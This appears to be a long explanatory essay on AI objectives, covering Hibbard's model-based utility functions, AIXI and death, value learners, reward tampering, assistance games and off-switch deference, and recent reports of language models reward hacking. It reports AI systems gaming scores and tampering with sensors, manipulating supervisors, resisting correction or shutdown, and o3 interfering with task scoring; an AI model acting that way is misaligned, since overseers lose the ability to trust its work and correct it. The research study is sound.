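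Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his own motives. He cares how his dogs are doing, and when he can't see them he relies on his beliefs about them, so he avoids delusions that would make those beliefs wrong. He applied the same reasoning to drugs in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that future by what he values now.

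He tested the remedy on two small artificial worlds. In one, the agent watches a switch that takes a random position every fourth step and stays there in between. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch.

| What the guess has to match | Honest view | Overwritten view |
|---|---|---|
| The position the agent sees | 0.875 | 1 |
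| The position of the switch in its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that leaves its view unaltered guesses the switch correctly on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining steps, or 87.5% of the time. If its score depends on what it sees, it does better by overwriting the view to match its guess. If its score depends on the switch itself, it leaves the view alone, because overwriting it would make the agent lose track of the switch and have to guess at random. In Hibbard's other world, the agent is scored on a variable that it never observes and must infer from two others, so a utility function of this kind can refer to hidden facts.

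*Model-based Utility Functions* gives these examples without a general proof. The agent keeps its observations accurate because it needs new information about a partly random world. In a fully predictable world, it would no longer have this reason to keep observing once it had learned the rules. That seems less worrying than ordinary wireheading, because the score would still depend on the switch and the agent would still know the switch's position.

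### Scoring the programs themselves

Hibbard's agent relies on its single most probable model. An informal proposal from 2012 stays closer to AIXI and lets the utility function examine every program that fits the history. With *u* as the utility function and *U* as the universal machine, the equation becomes

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1..o_m} u(q,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

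In the original equation, the rewards are outside the sum over programs, because every program in that sum prints the same percepts and therefore the same rewards. But the programs can differ in what they place behind the photograph, so the score has to go inside the sum, where it is calculated separately for each program. If programs with 98% of the weight describe a dirty kitchen behind the photograph, the plan to put up the photograph is worth only 0.02.

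This removes the incentive to create false percepts, provided that *u* correctly identifies what is happening in every program. But a program is only a string of bits that turns actions into percepts. One may represent the kitchen as a list of particles, another as a set of fields, and a third in a compressed form in which no separate part corresponds to the kitchen.

Some programs also differ in ways that no evidence can settle. Suppose one program simulates the people in the next room all the time, and another doesn't work out what they must have been doing until the robot opens the door. If both always print the same percepts, the ratio of their weights never changes. Whether anybody is in the room while the door is shut, and so whether anybody there can be happy, then depends on which program is shorter.

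### Finding John Smith

The designers have to write *u* before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer directly to the model's parts. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that they instead write specifications, which the agent later matches to structures in the model it has learned. If *u* should equal 1 "when John Smith is healthy", the designers might supply his name and address, a physical description and some photographs, and the agent would look for the part of its model that fits them. It would then have to find what represents his health in the model in the same way.

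How well this works depends on how much the designers know about the agent's world. They know the world of chess completely, so they can write the model and the utility function together. They know a good deal about the physical world, and Hibbard expects that they can write specifications flexible enough to find people, companies or crop yields in a learned model. They can't write a specification for a world they know nothing about. His method is therefore less general than AIXI with a reward, which needs no such knowledge from its designers.

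A specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. It may also match several things. In Hibbard's toy worlds, a short specification such as "the environment variable that is observed" fitted exactly one variable, but a description of John Smith might also fit his twin, a recording of him or a detailed simulation. As the agent learns more, the specification may come to match a different part of the model, so a goal that picked out the right man in the first year may not do so in the tenth.

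The agent's model can also be wrong. In Hibbard's example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard regards this as a simpler failure than wireheading, and AIXI's learning should correct many such mistakes. But learning does not correct a bad specification. If the specification for "healthy" also fits a man in a permanent coma with a perfect pulse, a better model only helps the agent find that outcome, much as it helped the smile-counting machine find pictures.

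### Asking a model of each person

Even if the matching were perfect, the designers would still have to state their intention without error. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard concludes from Muehlhauser and Helm's survey of psychology that people cannot accurately write down their own values. He compares the task to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had outperformed programs that used rules written by linguists. But an AI must be powerful to learn human values accurately, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values.

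Hibbard proposes to solve this in two stages. The first agent builds a model of the world, including each person's values, but does not act. Many separate AI systems of roughly human ability talk to people on its behalf, and the agent then reports the model that best explains its observations. Hibbard proves that it has no reason to report anything else, because the data is complete before the report and the report can't change it.

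The second agent acts, using this model to score possible futures. It places the model of each person in a simulation of the future, lets them look around for a while and asks for a score between 0 and 1. It then averages the answers, giving more credit for raising low scores than for raising high ones.

Hibbard's agent judges a simulated future by asking a model of each person as they were when the agent was created. If it asked the person as they would be in that future, it could raise its utility by changing people until they were easier to please, which was the error in Hibbard's 2001 proposal. He also fixes the list of people, so the agent gains nothing by creating new ones who are happy with anything.

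This is still a written utility function, though it refers to people's judgement instead of listing what they value. It removes the agent's reason to operate on their brains. But the systems that talk to people in the first stage must already be safe and about as capable as a human, which assumes part of what the design is meant to achieve. Each modelled person also judges a whole future after a short visit, so the agent will favour futures that make a good impression during the visit, as AIXI favoured work with hidden mistakes when an operator held the button.

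### When a history ends

A function that scores whole histories also has to score the ones that end. AIXI can't rule these out, because some of its programs fall silent, which is also why its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. If the prior gives 0.7 to one percept and 0.2 to the only other one, the missing 0.1 is the probability of no further percept. This shortfall is called the semimeasure loss:

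$$L(h,a) := 1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* is the next action and *e* runs over the percepts that might follow.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. An agent acts only in response to a percept, so if no percept comes, it never acts again. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it can't leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. This supports the claim, made by AIXI's defenders in the dispute over the anvil, that AIXI can reason about death without having the concept. But it also fixes the value of death at 0, even if the designers never considered what that value should be.

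One designer might score a robot's work from 0 to 1 at each step, while another counts mistakes and scores the same work from −1 to 0. The second scale is just the first with 1 subtracted, so decent work that scores 0.6 a step on the first scores −0.4 on the second. Over 1,000 steps, the totals are 600 and −400. Immediate death scores 0 on both scales, so the robot avoids death under the first scale and seeks it under the second.

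Subtracting a constant from the utility of each step doesn't change the ranking of policies when they all last for the same number of steps, because every total falls by the same amount. When a history can end early, a longer life means more subtractions, so subtracting a constant penalises survival and adding one rewards it.

Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, it takes one. They suggest that designers might use the second result as a safeguard by building an agent that will destroy itself once it is competent enough, before it becomes a threat to people. They also warn that an agent looking for a way to die is itself dangerous, and that giving it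 a reasonably safe way would be a significant design challenge.

### What an agent learns from surviving

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and its estimate of the risk of dying is biased because it only observes its own survival. Suppose it considers two hypotheses that predict the same percepts, except that the dangerous one gives it a 10% chance of dying at each step and the safe one gives it none. It begins 99% sure of the dangerous hypothesis. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so after 44 steps it considers the safe one more likely, and after 88 it is more than 99% sure of the safe one.

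If the dangerous hypothesis is true, only about 1% of such agents survive the first 44 steps, and all the survivors draw the wrong conclusion, because only their own death could have corrected them. Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying on its actual course eventually falls to zero.

This makes AIXI overconfident only about the risks it has taken. If it always walks away from a cliff, it never gets evidence about jumping, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

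### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should count as death. In an environment they call "perilous", a safe action pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2^−*t*, so always playing safe, which earns 1 at every step, is worth 1 in total.

An agent that always takes the risk receives its reward at step *t* with probability 2^−*t*. Its expected total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which is less than it would expect from playing safe.

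The alternative is to treat the loss as ignorance. A program that falls silent has failed to make a prediction, which doesn't mean that the world ends at that point. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, and the agent needs a rule for acting when it doesn't know which. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, known as the Choquet integral, which assigns the missing probability to the worst continuation possible. They also mention normalisation, the rescaling they applied to joint AIXI's prior, which in effect disregards the silent programs. The choice affects what the agent should do:

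| Reading of the missing probability | Assumed reward after the predictions stop | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The pessimistic agent takes the risk because the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives some reward. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would give none, and the risky policy would be worth 2/3 again. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death reading and the pessimistic reading always agree when rewards are never negative and can be 0. AIXI's rewards usually meet these conditions, which may explain why the difference received little attention.

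Subtracting a small constant from both rewards can also reverse the choice under the death reading. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.4 for the safe action and 1.4 for the risky one. Taking the risk is then worth 1.4/3, or about 0.47, which is more than 0.4, so the agent takes the risk although both rewards are still positive. Subtracting 3 instead makes playing safe worth −2 and taking the risk worth −1/3.

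Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match an agent's real chance of death. The anvil example gives reason to doubt it, because a program that models the crushed camera would keep printing black pictures and lose no probability. The pessimistic reading has a technical advantage, because under suitable conditions a computer can approximate the value of a policy from below. But Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

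A written utility function lets designers choose what value to give a history that ends. They can subtract the same constant from the steps after death as from the steps before it, which restores the original ranking. They could also give a high score to a history that ends after the kitchen is clean. But a history ends in this sense when a program stops producing output, which may have little to do with whether somebody has switched the robot off.

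### A goal that the agent keeps

If the designers find a mistake in *u* later, the agent won't correct it for them. *Model-based Utility Functions* proves that an agent free to rewrite itself won't change its utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, that the discount is constant and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The result holds because the agent judges a proposed utility function by its current one, and by that standard an agent with a different goal can't do better.

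Suppose the designers wrote that the kitchen should contain no dirt, and the robot has locked the door so that nobody can cook. This scores 1 by its utility function. The designers meant a clean kitchen that people can use, and a robot with that goal would let some dirt in and score, say, 0.7 by the present function. The robot may understand what they meant, but it has no reason to adopt that goal. If they could change its program, which the proof rules out, it would have a reason to stop them.

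Writing down a utility function therefore removes one way the agent's objective can differ from what its designers intended. The function can refer to the kitchen itself, which a reward never does, so an agent that identifies the kitchen correctly gains nothing from false percepts. The designers can still write the wrong function, and the agent can still match it to the wrong part of its model. These mistakes are harder to correct than mistakes with a reward button, because an operator with a button can change what she rewards next. The designers have to finish the function before they know what model the agent will learn, unless they build an agent that treats what they wrote as evidence of what they want, not as a definitive statement of it.

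## An agent that has to learn what to value

*Learning What to Value*, by Daniel Dewey, criticises reward maximisers and then proposes agents called value learners, which can be designed without anyone knowing the right utility function in advance. The designers supply a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for judging from experience how likely each one is to be right. The agent treats a smile, a button press or a written instruction as evidence about its goal rather than as the goal itself.

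### An average over possible goals

Dewey keeps AIXI's way of predicting and planning and replaces the sum of rewards with an average over the candidates. In simplified notation, the agent chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a}\sum_{h} P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\sum_{U} P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here *h*₍<ₖ₎ is the history so far, *a* is an action the agent is considering, *h* is a complete history that might follow if the agent also acts well later, and *U* runs over the candidate utility functions. The inner sum scores one possible future under every candidate, weighting each score by that candidate's probability. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that these are the probabilities that would hold if that future happened, so the agent's plans take into account what it will learn about its goal.

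The smile counter shows the difference this makes. Suppose one candidate says that the designers want people to be well, and the other that they want pictures of smiles. Making people happy scores 0.7 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, while showing pictures to the camera scores 0 and 1. If the agent is 99% sure that the designers want people to be well, the expected utilities are

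- making people happy: 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.693
- showing pictures: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The value learner makes people happy whenever it is more than about 59% sure that this is what the designers want. Being 99% sure therefore decides its choice, even though the same confidence made no difference to AIXI's.

A value learner also has a reason to ask what someone wants. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that can take a sandwich to a person's home or workplace. Suppose the drone is 60% sure that she wants it at work. Flying straight there has an expected utility of 0.6. If asking her first settles the question but the delay reduces utility by 0.05, asking has an expected utility of 0.95, so the drone asks.

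The designers still fix the rule *P*(*U* | *h*), which determines what counts as evidence for which goal, and the agent will never revise it. The inner sum depends only on the history *h*, so it is itself a fixed utility function, which the generalised AIXI of *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* could maximise if the function is continuous. If the rule treats every smile on camera as proof that the designers are content, the value learner will also show pictures of smiles to the camera.

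### Rewards as evidence

Dewey left the choice of evidence to the designers. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to use the ordinary reward, because it is as easy to give as a press of a button. Their model distinguishes the reward that the designers mean to give from the number that arrives:

- The true reward *ř* = *u*\*(*s*) is the designers' own score for the state of the world *s*, where *u*\* is their true utility function.
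- The self-delusion function *d* plays the part of the program in the delusion box, and leaves the reward unchanged if the sensor is intact.
- The observed reward *r* = *d*(*ř*) is all that the agent receives.

The agent has two sets of beliefs about the reward. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the sensor will read *r* in state *s*. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total probability of the candidate utility functions that give *s* a score of *r*. When the agent receives a reward, it discards every candidate that gives the state a different score.

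By itself, this is no improvement over a reward maximiser. Every candidate that survives a reading of *r* gives the state a utility of *r*, so their average is also *r*. In one of the paper's examples, a chess program assigns a probability of two-thirds to a loss being worth −1 and one-third to its being worth +1. It loses on purpose and sets its sensor to +1. This reading eliminates the more likely candidate, so the program calculates that losing was worth +1 all along.

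Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent take an action only if *B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*) for every reward *r* in every state *s* the action might lead to. The chess program's trick fails this test because *B* assigns probability 1 to a reading of +1, while *C* assigns it only 1/3.

The agent can still learn under this restriction. The restriction implies that, before acting, the agent expects its belief in each candidate to stay the same on average, but the reward it then receives may change that belief a great deal. The paper compares this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

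For an agent restricted in this way, the paper proves that the value of an action *a* reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent ranks its actions by the states they lead to, which it judges by its current beliefs about the goal. The observed reward is no longer part of this calculation, so the agent gains nothing from a false reading.

### A sensor that always reads 1

Suppose a robot is in a kitchen where the plates are clean and the floor is dirty. It considers it equally likely that its designers care only about the plates or that they want both the plates and the floor clean. The current state of the kitchen has a utility of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected utility is 0.5.

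If the robot scrubs the floor, there is a 90% chance that the kitchen ends up scoring 1 under both candidates. There is a 10% chance that the robot breaks the plates and scores 0 under both, so scrubbing has an expected utility of 0.9. The robot could instead rewire its sensor to read 1 and leave the kitchen unchanged.

| Agent | Tampering | Scrubbing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 1 | 0.9 | Tampers |
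| Value learner that trusts every reading | 1 | 0.9 | Tampers |
| Value learner that knows the reading is worthless | 0.5 | 0.9 | Scrubs |
| Value learner with the restriction | Not allowed | 0.9 | Scrubs |

A rewired sensor reads 1 whichever candidate is right, so its reading is no evidence for either one. A robot that accounts for this keeps each candidate at 50% and expects a score of 0.5 from tampering. But a robot that treats the reading as evidence concludes that the designers care only about the plates, and gives its untouched kitchen a score of 1.

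Everitt and Hutter fear that designers could seldom build an agent that understands when a reading is worthless, even though this looks like the simplest cure. The designers would have to specify how each state of the world affects the sensor, and if the agent represents the world in a neural network, they may not be able to tell which states involve tampering. The restriction needs only the two probabilities. Here, *B* gives a reading of 1 a probability of 1 after tampering and *C* gives it 0.5, so the restriction rules out tampering.

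### The theorem's conditions

The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It assumes that *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensor is intact, and that at least one action passes the test. For the agent to learn the true utility function as well, the sensor must stay intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. This condition may not hold, because the agent could damage the sensor by accident or somebody else could tamper with it.

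The designers have to make *B* and *C* agree. One way is to take a few situations in which they know the sensor is intact and work out which candidate probabilities would explain the rewards the agent predicts there. Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy model with 20 states, 10 candidates and 7 levels of reward, where two well-chosen situations were enough. The reward maximiser always went to a state where its sensor showed the highest number. The restricted agent chose among permitted states, which under most settings were all free of tampering. Both agents could move to any state, so the experiment confirms the algebra but is little evidence about harder problems.

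The candidates also need to be about the world. The candidate "the goal is a high reading" is consistent with every reading the agent could get, tampered or not, just as no evidence could refute AIXI's hypothesis that the button was what mattered. Designers have to leave such candidates out or give them very little weight.

### Questions that produce convenient answers

An agent that learns its values may prefer some answers to others. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give the example of a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a question worded to make the answer almost certainly "paperclips". Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when such a preference is a problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

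Suppose the robot can make 10 paperclips or 4 pencils, thinks the supervisor is equally likely to want either, and scores 1 for each item of the kind she wants. A neutral question reveals which she wants, so the robot expects to score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 by asking it. If the robot believes every answer, it expects to score 10 by asking the leading question, because that question makes paperclips the goal.

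A robot that reasons consistently about evidence knows that the leading question would produce the same answer either way. Hearing that answer would leave it only 50% sure of the goal, and making paperclips would be worth 5, so it asks the neutral question. The incentive to manipulate the supervisor disappears when the part of the agent that interprets evidence has at least as much information as the part that makes plans.

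In practice, engineers often build these parts separately. They could then test each plan by comparing the agent's current belief in each candidate with the belief it expects to have later. Asking the neutral question passes because the expected belief in paperclips stays at 0.5, but asking the leading question fails because it raises that belief to 1. This test extends the 2016 restriction to longer plans, but in some cases no plan may pass.

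### Sources of misalignment and their remedies

The 2018 report distinguishes reward functions that designers program in advance, rewards that a person gives directly, and value learning, in which a system keeps learning a reward function from human data. It also describes which parts of each arrangement could be wrong from the start and which the agent could alter. A 2019 paper on reward tampering replaced the report, but the earlier version covers more of the ways an objective can fail.

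| What goes wrong | Example in the report | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alters the reward signal | A program that maintains computers finds the variable holding its reward and increases it | Score imagined futures with the present reward function |
| The agent alters the reward function | An agent sends itself an update that always gives the maximum | The same, in an agent that foresees how a new goal would change its later actions |
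| The designers choose the wrong reward function | A boat in a racing game circles to collect points and never finishes | Keep learning from people |
| The agent's observations are false | A surveillance system blacks out its cameras and so sees no crime | Let people correct the reward function, which helps only partly |
| The agent corrupts the human data | A city's AI manager submits citizens' feedback itself | Use data about other situations, and test plans for manipulation |

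The remedy for an altered reward signal works the same way as a written utility function that the agent keeps. The agent uses its current function to score every plan, including any plan to change the scoring.

Data about other situations helps because a reward gives information only about the moment at which it arrives. If the agent has corrupted its data at that moment, the reward can be high even though something is wrong. But the agent can still learn from a designer who said last week, before anything was corrupted, that she would hate to find the robot holding a photograph in front of its camera. Comparing many such statements also reduces the influence of any single corrupted source. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that nobody knows how rich the data has to be.

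The report also shows that even a system built to learn people's wishes can fail to act on what it has learned. Suppose the agent has worked out that people condemn stealing, but the component that learns the reward function has received no data about it. If the agent scores its plans using what that component has learned so far, it steals and stops only after people object. If it scores them using the data it expects to receive, it foresees the objection and doesn't steal, but it can also plan to produce misleading data. A compromise is to use the data that would have arrived under some default policy, which prevents the agent from influencing the data but also from asking its own questions.

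### When the right goal isn't on the list

A value learner cannot learn the designers' true goal if that goal is not among its candidates. Suppose it has only two candidates, A and B, and both are wrong. Of 100 choices that it sees the designers make, 70 agree with A and 60 with B. To allow for human error, the agent assumes that people follow their goal 90% of the time. If A and B began with equal probability, A is now 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely as B. The agent is practically certain that A is the designers' goal, even though 30 of the 100 choices disagree with A.

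All of the candidate utility functions may be wrong. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true utility function. An agent that is uncertain only about which function a person has does not allow for the possibility that she has none. This is a serious objection to a machine that is supposed to learn everything people care about. It matters less for the kitchen robot, because a person can have clear preferences about plates without having a complete ranking of all possible worlds.

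The rule for interpreting evidence raises a similar difficulty. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes its writer spending a day writing and deleting drafts while cursing the keyboard, and asks whether a machine should infer that he likes doing this. Designers who want to avoid listing human values must still write correct rules for inferring them from behaviour.

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, replied to the essay that this is real progress. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write a method that finds it and prove that the method is correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but added that this doesn't mean anyone knows the rule. A method for finding square roots can be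 checked against the definition of a square root, but human values so far have no such definition. MIRI's *The Value Learning Problem* likewise describes open problems in learning values from labelled examples.

### Assistance games

In the designs so far, people supply evidence and the agent interprets it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which makes the person a second player. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function. The human knows the function's parameters, but the assistant knows only how probable each possible setting is.

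Because the human and the robot want the same outcome, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. Suppose she wants tea and can start by boiling water, which she would also need for coffee, or by taking out the teapot. Taking out the teapot first gives the robot more information. If she boils water first, a robot that expects her to choose informative actions can treat this as evidence that she doesn't want tea, since she would probably have started with the teapot if she did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the best pairs of human and robot strategies in this way. It notes that computing them is still too slow for a robot at work, and explores strategies that the robot can compute as it acts.

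Other recent work also focuses on computation. Earlier experiments mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid, whereas *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the human and the assistant to both learn over repeated rounds, and compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned. These results make assistance games more practical, but they take the set of possible goals as given.

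### An assistant that stops deferring

Assistance games attracted safety researchers partly because an uncertain assistant has a reason to let people switch it off. The 2022 essay explains this with a machine that has been making blue paperclips when its programmer lunges for the switch. That rules out blue paperclips and leaves, say, a 50% probability each for red paperclips and yellow staples. Suppose people would achieve 80% of what they want without the machine:

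| What the machine does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Acts on its best guess | 0.5 |
| Lets people switch it off | 0.8 |
| Stays on, finds out what they want, then acts | 0.95 |

If the machine could only guess or switch off, it would let itself be switched off. MIRI objects that staying on to learn is better still, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned all it can from people, it has no further use for their corrections.

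This does no harm if the machine has learned the right goal. But suppose people want neither paperclips nor staples. The machine asks for their favourite colour, hears "red" and makes red paperclips. People try to stop it, but their reason is not among the candidates it considers. It can attribute their protests to human error, like the agent that favoured a wrong goal by 3.5 billion to one.

Russell maintained that the machine would eventually allow itself to be switched off. He described it as starting from a weak prior over utility functions and converging gradually. If the prior gives the true function some weight, continued protests should move the machine towards it, provided that the machine interprets them correctly. The objection therefore leaves open the possibility that value learning can succeed, but it shows that uncertainty stops protecting people when the candidate functions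 or the rules of evidence are wrong, which is when designers want an off-switch.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a pessimistic variant of AIXI that still maximises reward but sometimes defers to human mentors by handing them control. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar situations in which it can't rule out low ones, and it never starts exploring on its own. If the mentors are safe, the agent avoids actions that they would avoid. Its caution comes from the novelty of a situation, so it can remain cautious without being uncertain about what people want. But it never tries to find out what they want, and it learns what they intend only from the rewards and the mentors' example.

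## Language models that can state the intention and still pursue the score

A value learner has to find out what people want while it works. Language models acquire much of that knowledge before anyone gives them a task, by learning to predict huge amounts of text in which people explain what they want and complain when they don't get it. They can usually state a user's intention, so researchers can test whether knowing it stops them from pursuing a score instead. What researchers can learn about AIXI from these tests depends partly on how similar language models are to it.

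### Approximations that a computer can run

Joel Veness and colleagues published an early working approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI, in 2011. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes it as a combination of a context-tree mixture and Monte Carlo planning. The context-tree mixture replaces AIXI's infinite list of programs with simple models that predict the next bit from the last few bits of the history. Monte Carlo planning replaces the search through every possible future with a random sample of futures. The agent learned to play small games, including a version of Pac-Man in which it could observe only part of the game, but its models were far too simple to represent a designer's intention.

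Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of AIXI's planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* describes it as an approximation that predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through all sequences of actions. In chess, it would estimate how the game would go after each possible move if it then played as usual, and pick the move with the best forecast. Meulemans and colleagues note that its behaviour converges on AIXI's only under additional assumptions, including that its own policy is among the policies it considers.

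Kim and Lee's AIQI (2026) also has no model of the environment. It uses its history to predict the total reward over the next *H* steps for each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. If *H* is 10, the most recent action whose total is known at step 100 is the one taken at step 90, because the rewards that count towards later actions are still arriving. Kim and Lee prove that a suitably configured AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best achievable reward if its hypotheses include a correct predictor of its own rewards. Most practical reinforcement learning also works without a model of the environment, so AIQI brings the theory closer to real systems.

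### Pretraining as universal prediction

Self-AIXI and AIQI rely on a good predictor for most of what AIXI achieves by planning. Engineers build a powerful predictor when they pretrain a language model, adjusting it to reduce its log loss on text. Log loss penalises the model for giving a low probability to the word that came next. A probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the loss, and a probability of 1/8 adds three. The total is roughly the length the text would have if the model were used to compress it, so a model with a lower loss compresses better. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, interpret this training as a way for a network to approximate Bayesian prediction over the processes that produced its data.

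In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues argue that if a predictor can do most of what AIXI does, and a large enough network could in principle learn universal prediction, then pretraining on internet text is a resource-bounded approximation of the ideal that improves with scale. Adding explicit planning would give a general agent. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They leave open how much of this planning the software around current models supplies, and how far models learn to make decisions through reinforcement learning. They also say today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

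*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes an earlier step in the argument. A low loss shows that a model predicts its data well, but not that it weights explanations by program length, as Solomonoff's method does.

Even a predictor that is close to the ideal on average can be far from it in rare cases. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor whose expected loss exceeds the ideal by η bits. In an environment with prior weight *w*, the upper bound on its total error rises from about log₂(1/*w*) to about log₂(1/*w*) + η/*w*, ignoring constant factors. If *w* is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the ideal predictor's bound is about 20, and an excess loss of 0.001 bits adds about 1,050 to it.

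Suwandi shows that planning with such a predictor can make this worse, because the agent chooses which situations to enter, and training doesn't constrain predictions about situations it didn't cover. If the predictor correctly predicts 0.6 for a familiar plan and wrongly predicts 0.9 for an untried one, the agent picks the untried one. Suwandi adds that no existing argument shows that a deployed model is close enough to the ideal for the paper's guarantees to apply.

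A pretrained model therefore corresponds at most to AIXI's beliefs. AIXI's goal comes from its reward, and pretraining has no reward beyond accurate prediction. Developers add other rewards later, when they use reinforcement learning to improve a model at tasks such as programming.

### What o3 answered about its own cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what models did after such training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave programming and AI research tasks to several models, including OpenAI's o3. On some tasks o3 got high scores by interfering with the scoring or finding a stored answer instead of solving the problem.

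METR then asked o3 ten times whether one of these plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted, so it didn't always recognise its cheating.

An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 considered the user's intention while planning. METR therefore built a classifier to look for cheating in the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. In the flagged cases that METR reviewed, o3's private reasoning about the cheat was similar to the description in its output, so the cheating was deliberate. The review doesn't show that o3 was weighing the user's wishes against the score.

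Clearer instructions hardly helped when METR added different sentences to the prompt of one task and ran o3 20 times with each. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs. When the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19 of 20, an increase that could easily be due to chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR also paid people to get the best scores they could on its tasks, and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

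These results support the smile-counter argument, in which a machine's confidence about what its designers intended does not affect its choice. They also count against Loosemore's optimism about swarm relaxation, because language models are closer to that design than to his logical machine.

METR detected o3 cheating in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, though it may have missed some. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Cheating was more than 43 times as common across RE-Bench as on HCAST, perhaps because o3 could see the entire scoring function or because the tasks were harder. The low rate on HCAST is good news for users, but it is weak evidence about o3's motives, because AIXI would also work honestly wherever cheating was impossible or too risky.

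### A model that sets its own reward

METR tested finished models, so its results don't show directly how training produces such behaviour. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes an experiment that does. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They trained each model for 500 rounds under three conditions:

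| Condition | Does the model grade its work? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between the grade Llama gave itself and its external score was about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

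Models in the honest condition also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, although this brought them no reward. Control over the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 overrating. Inflating grades also did not always replace doing the task, since Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

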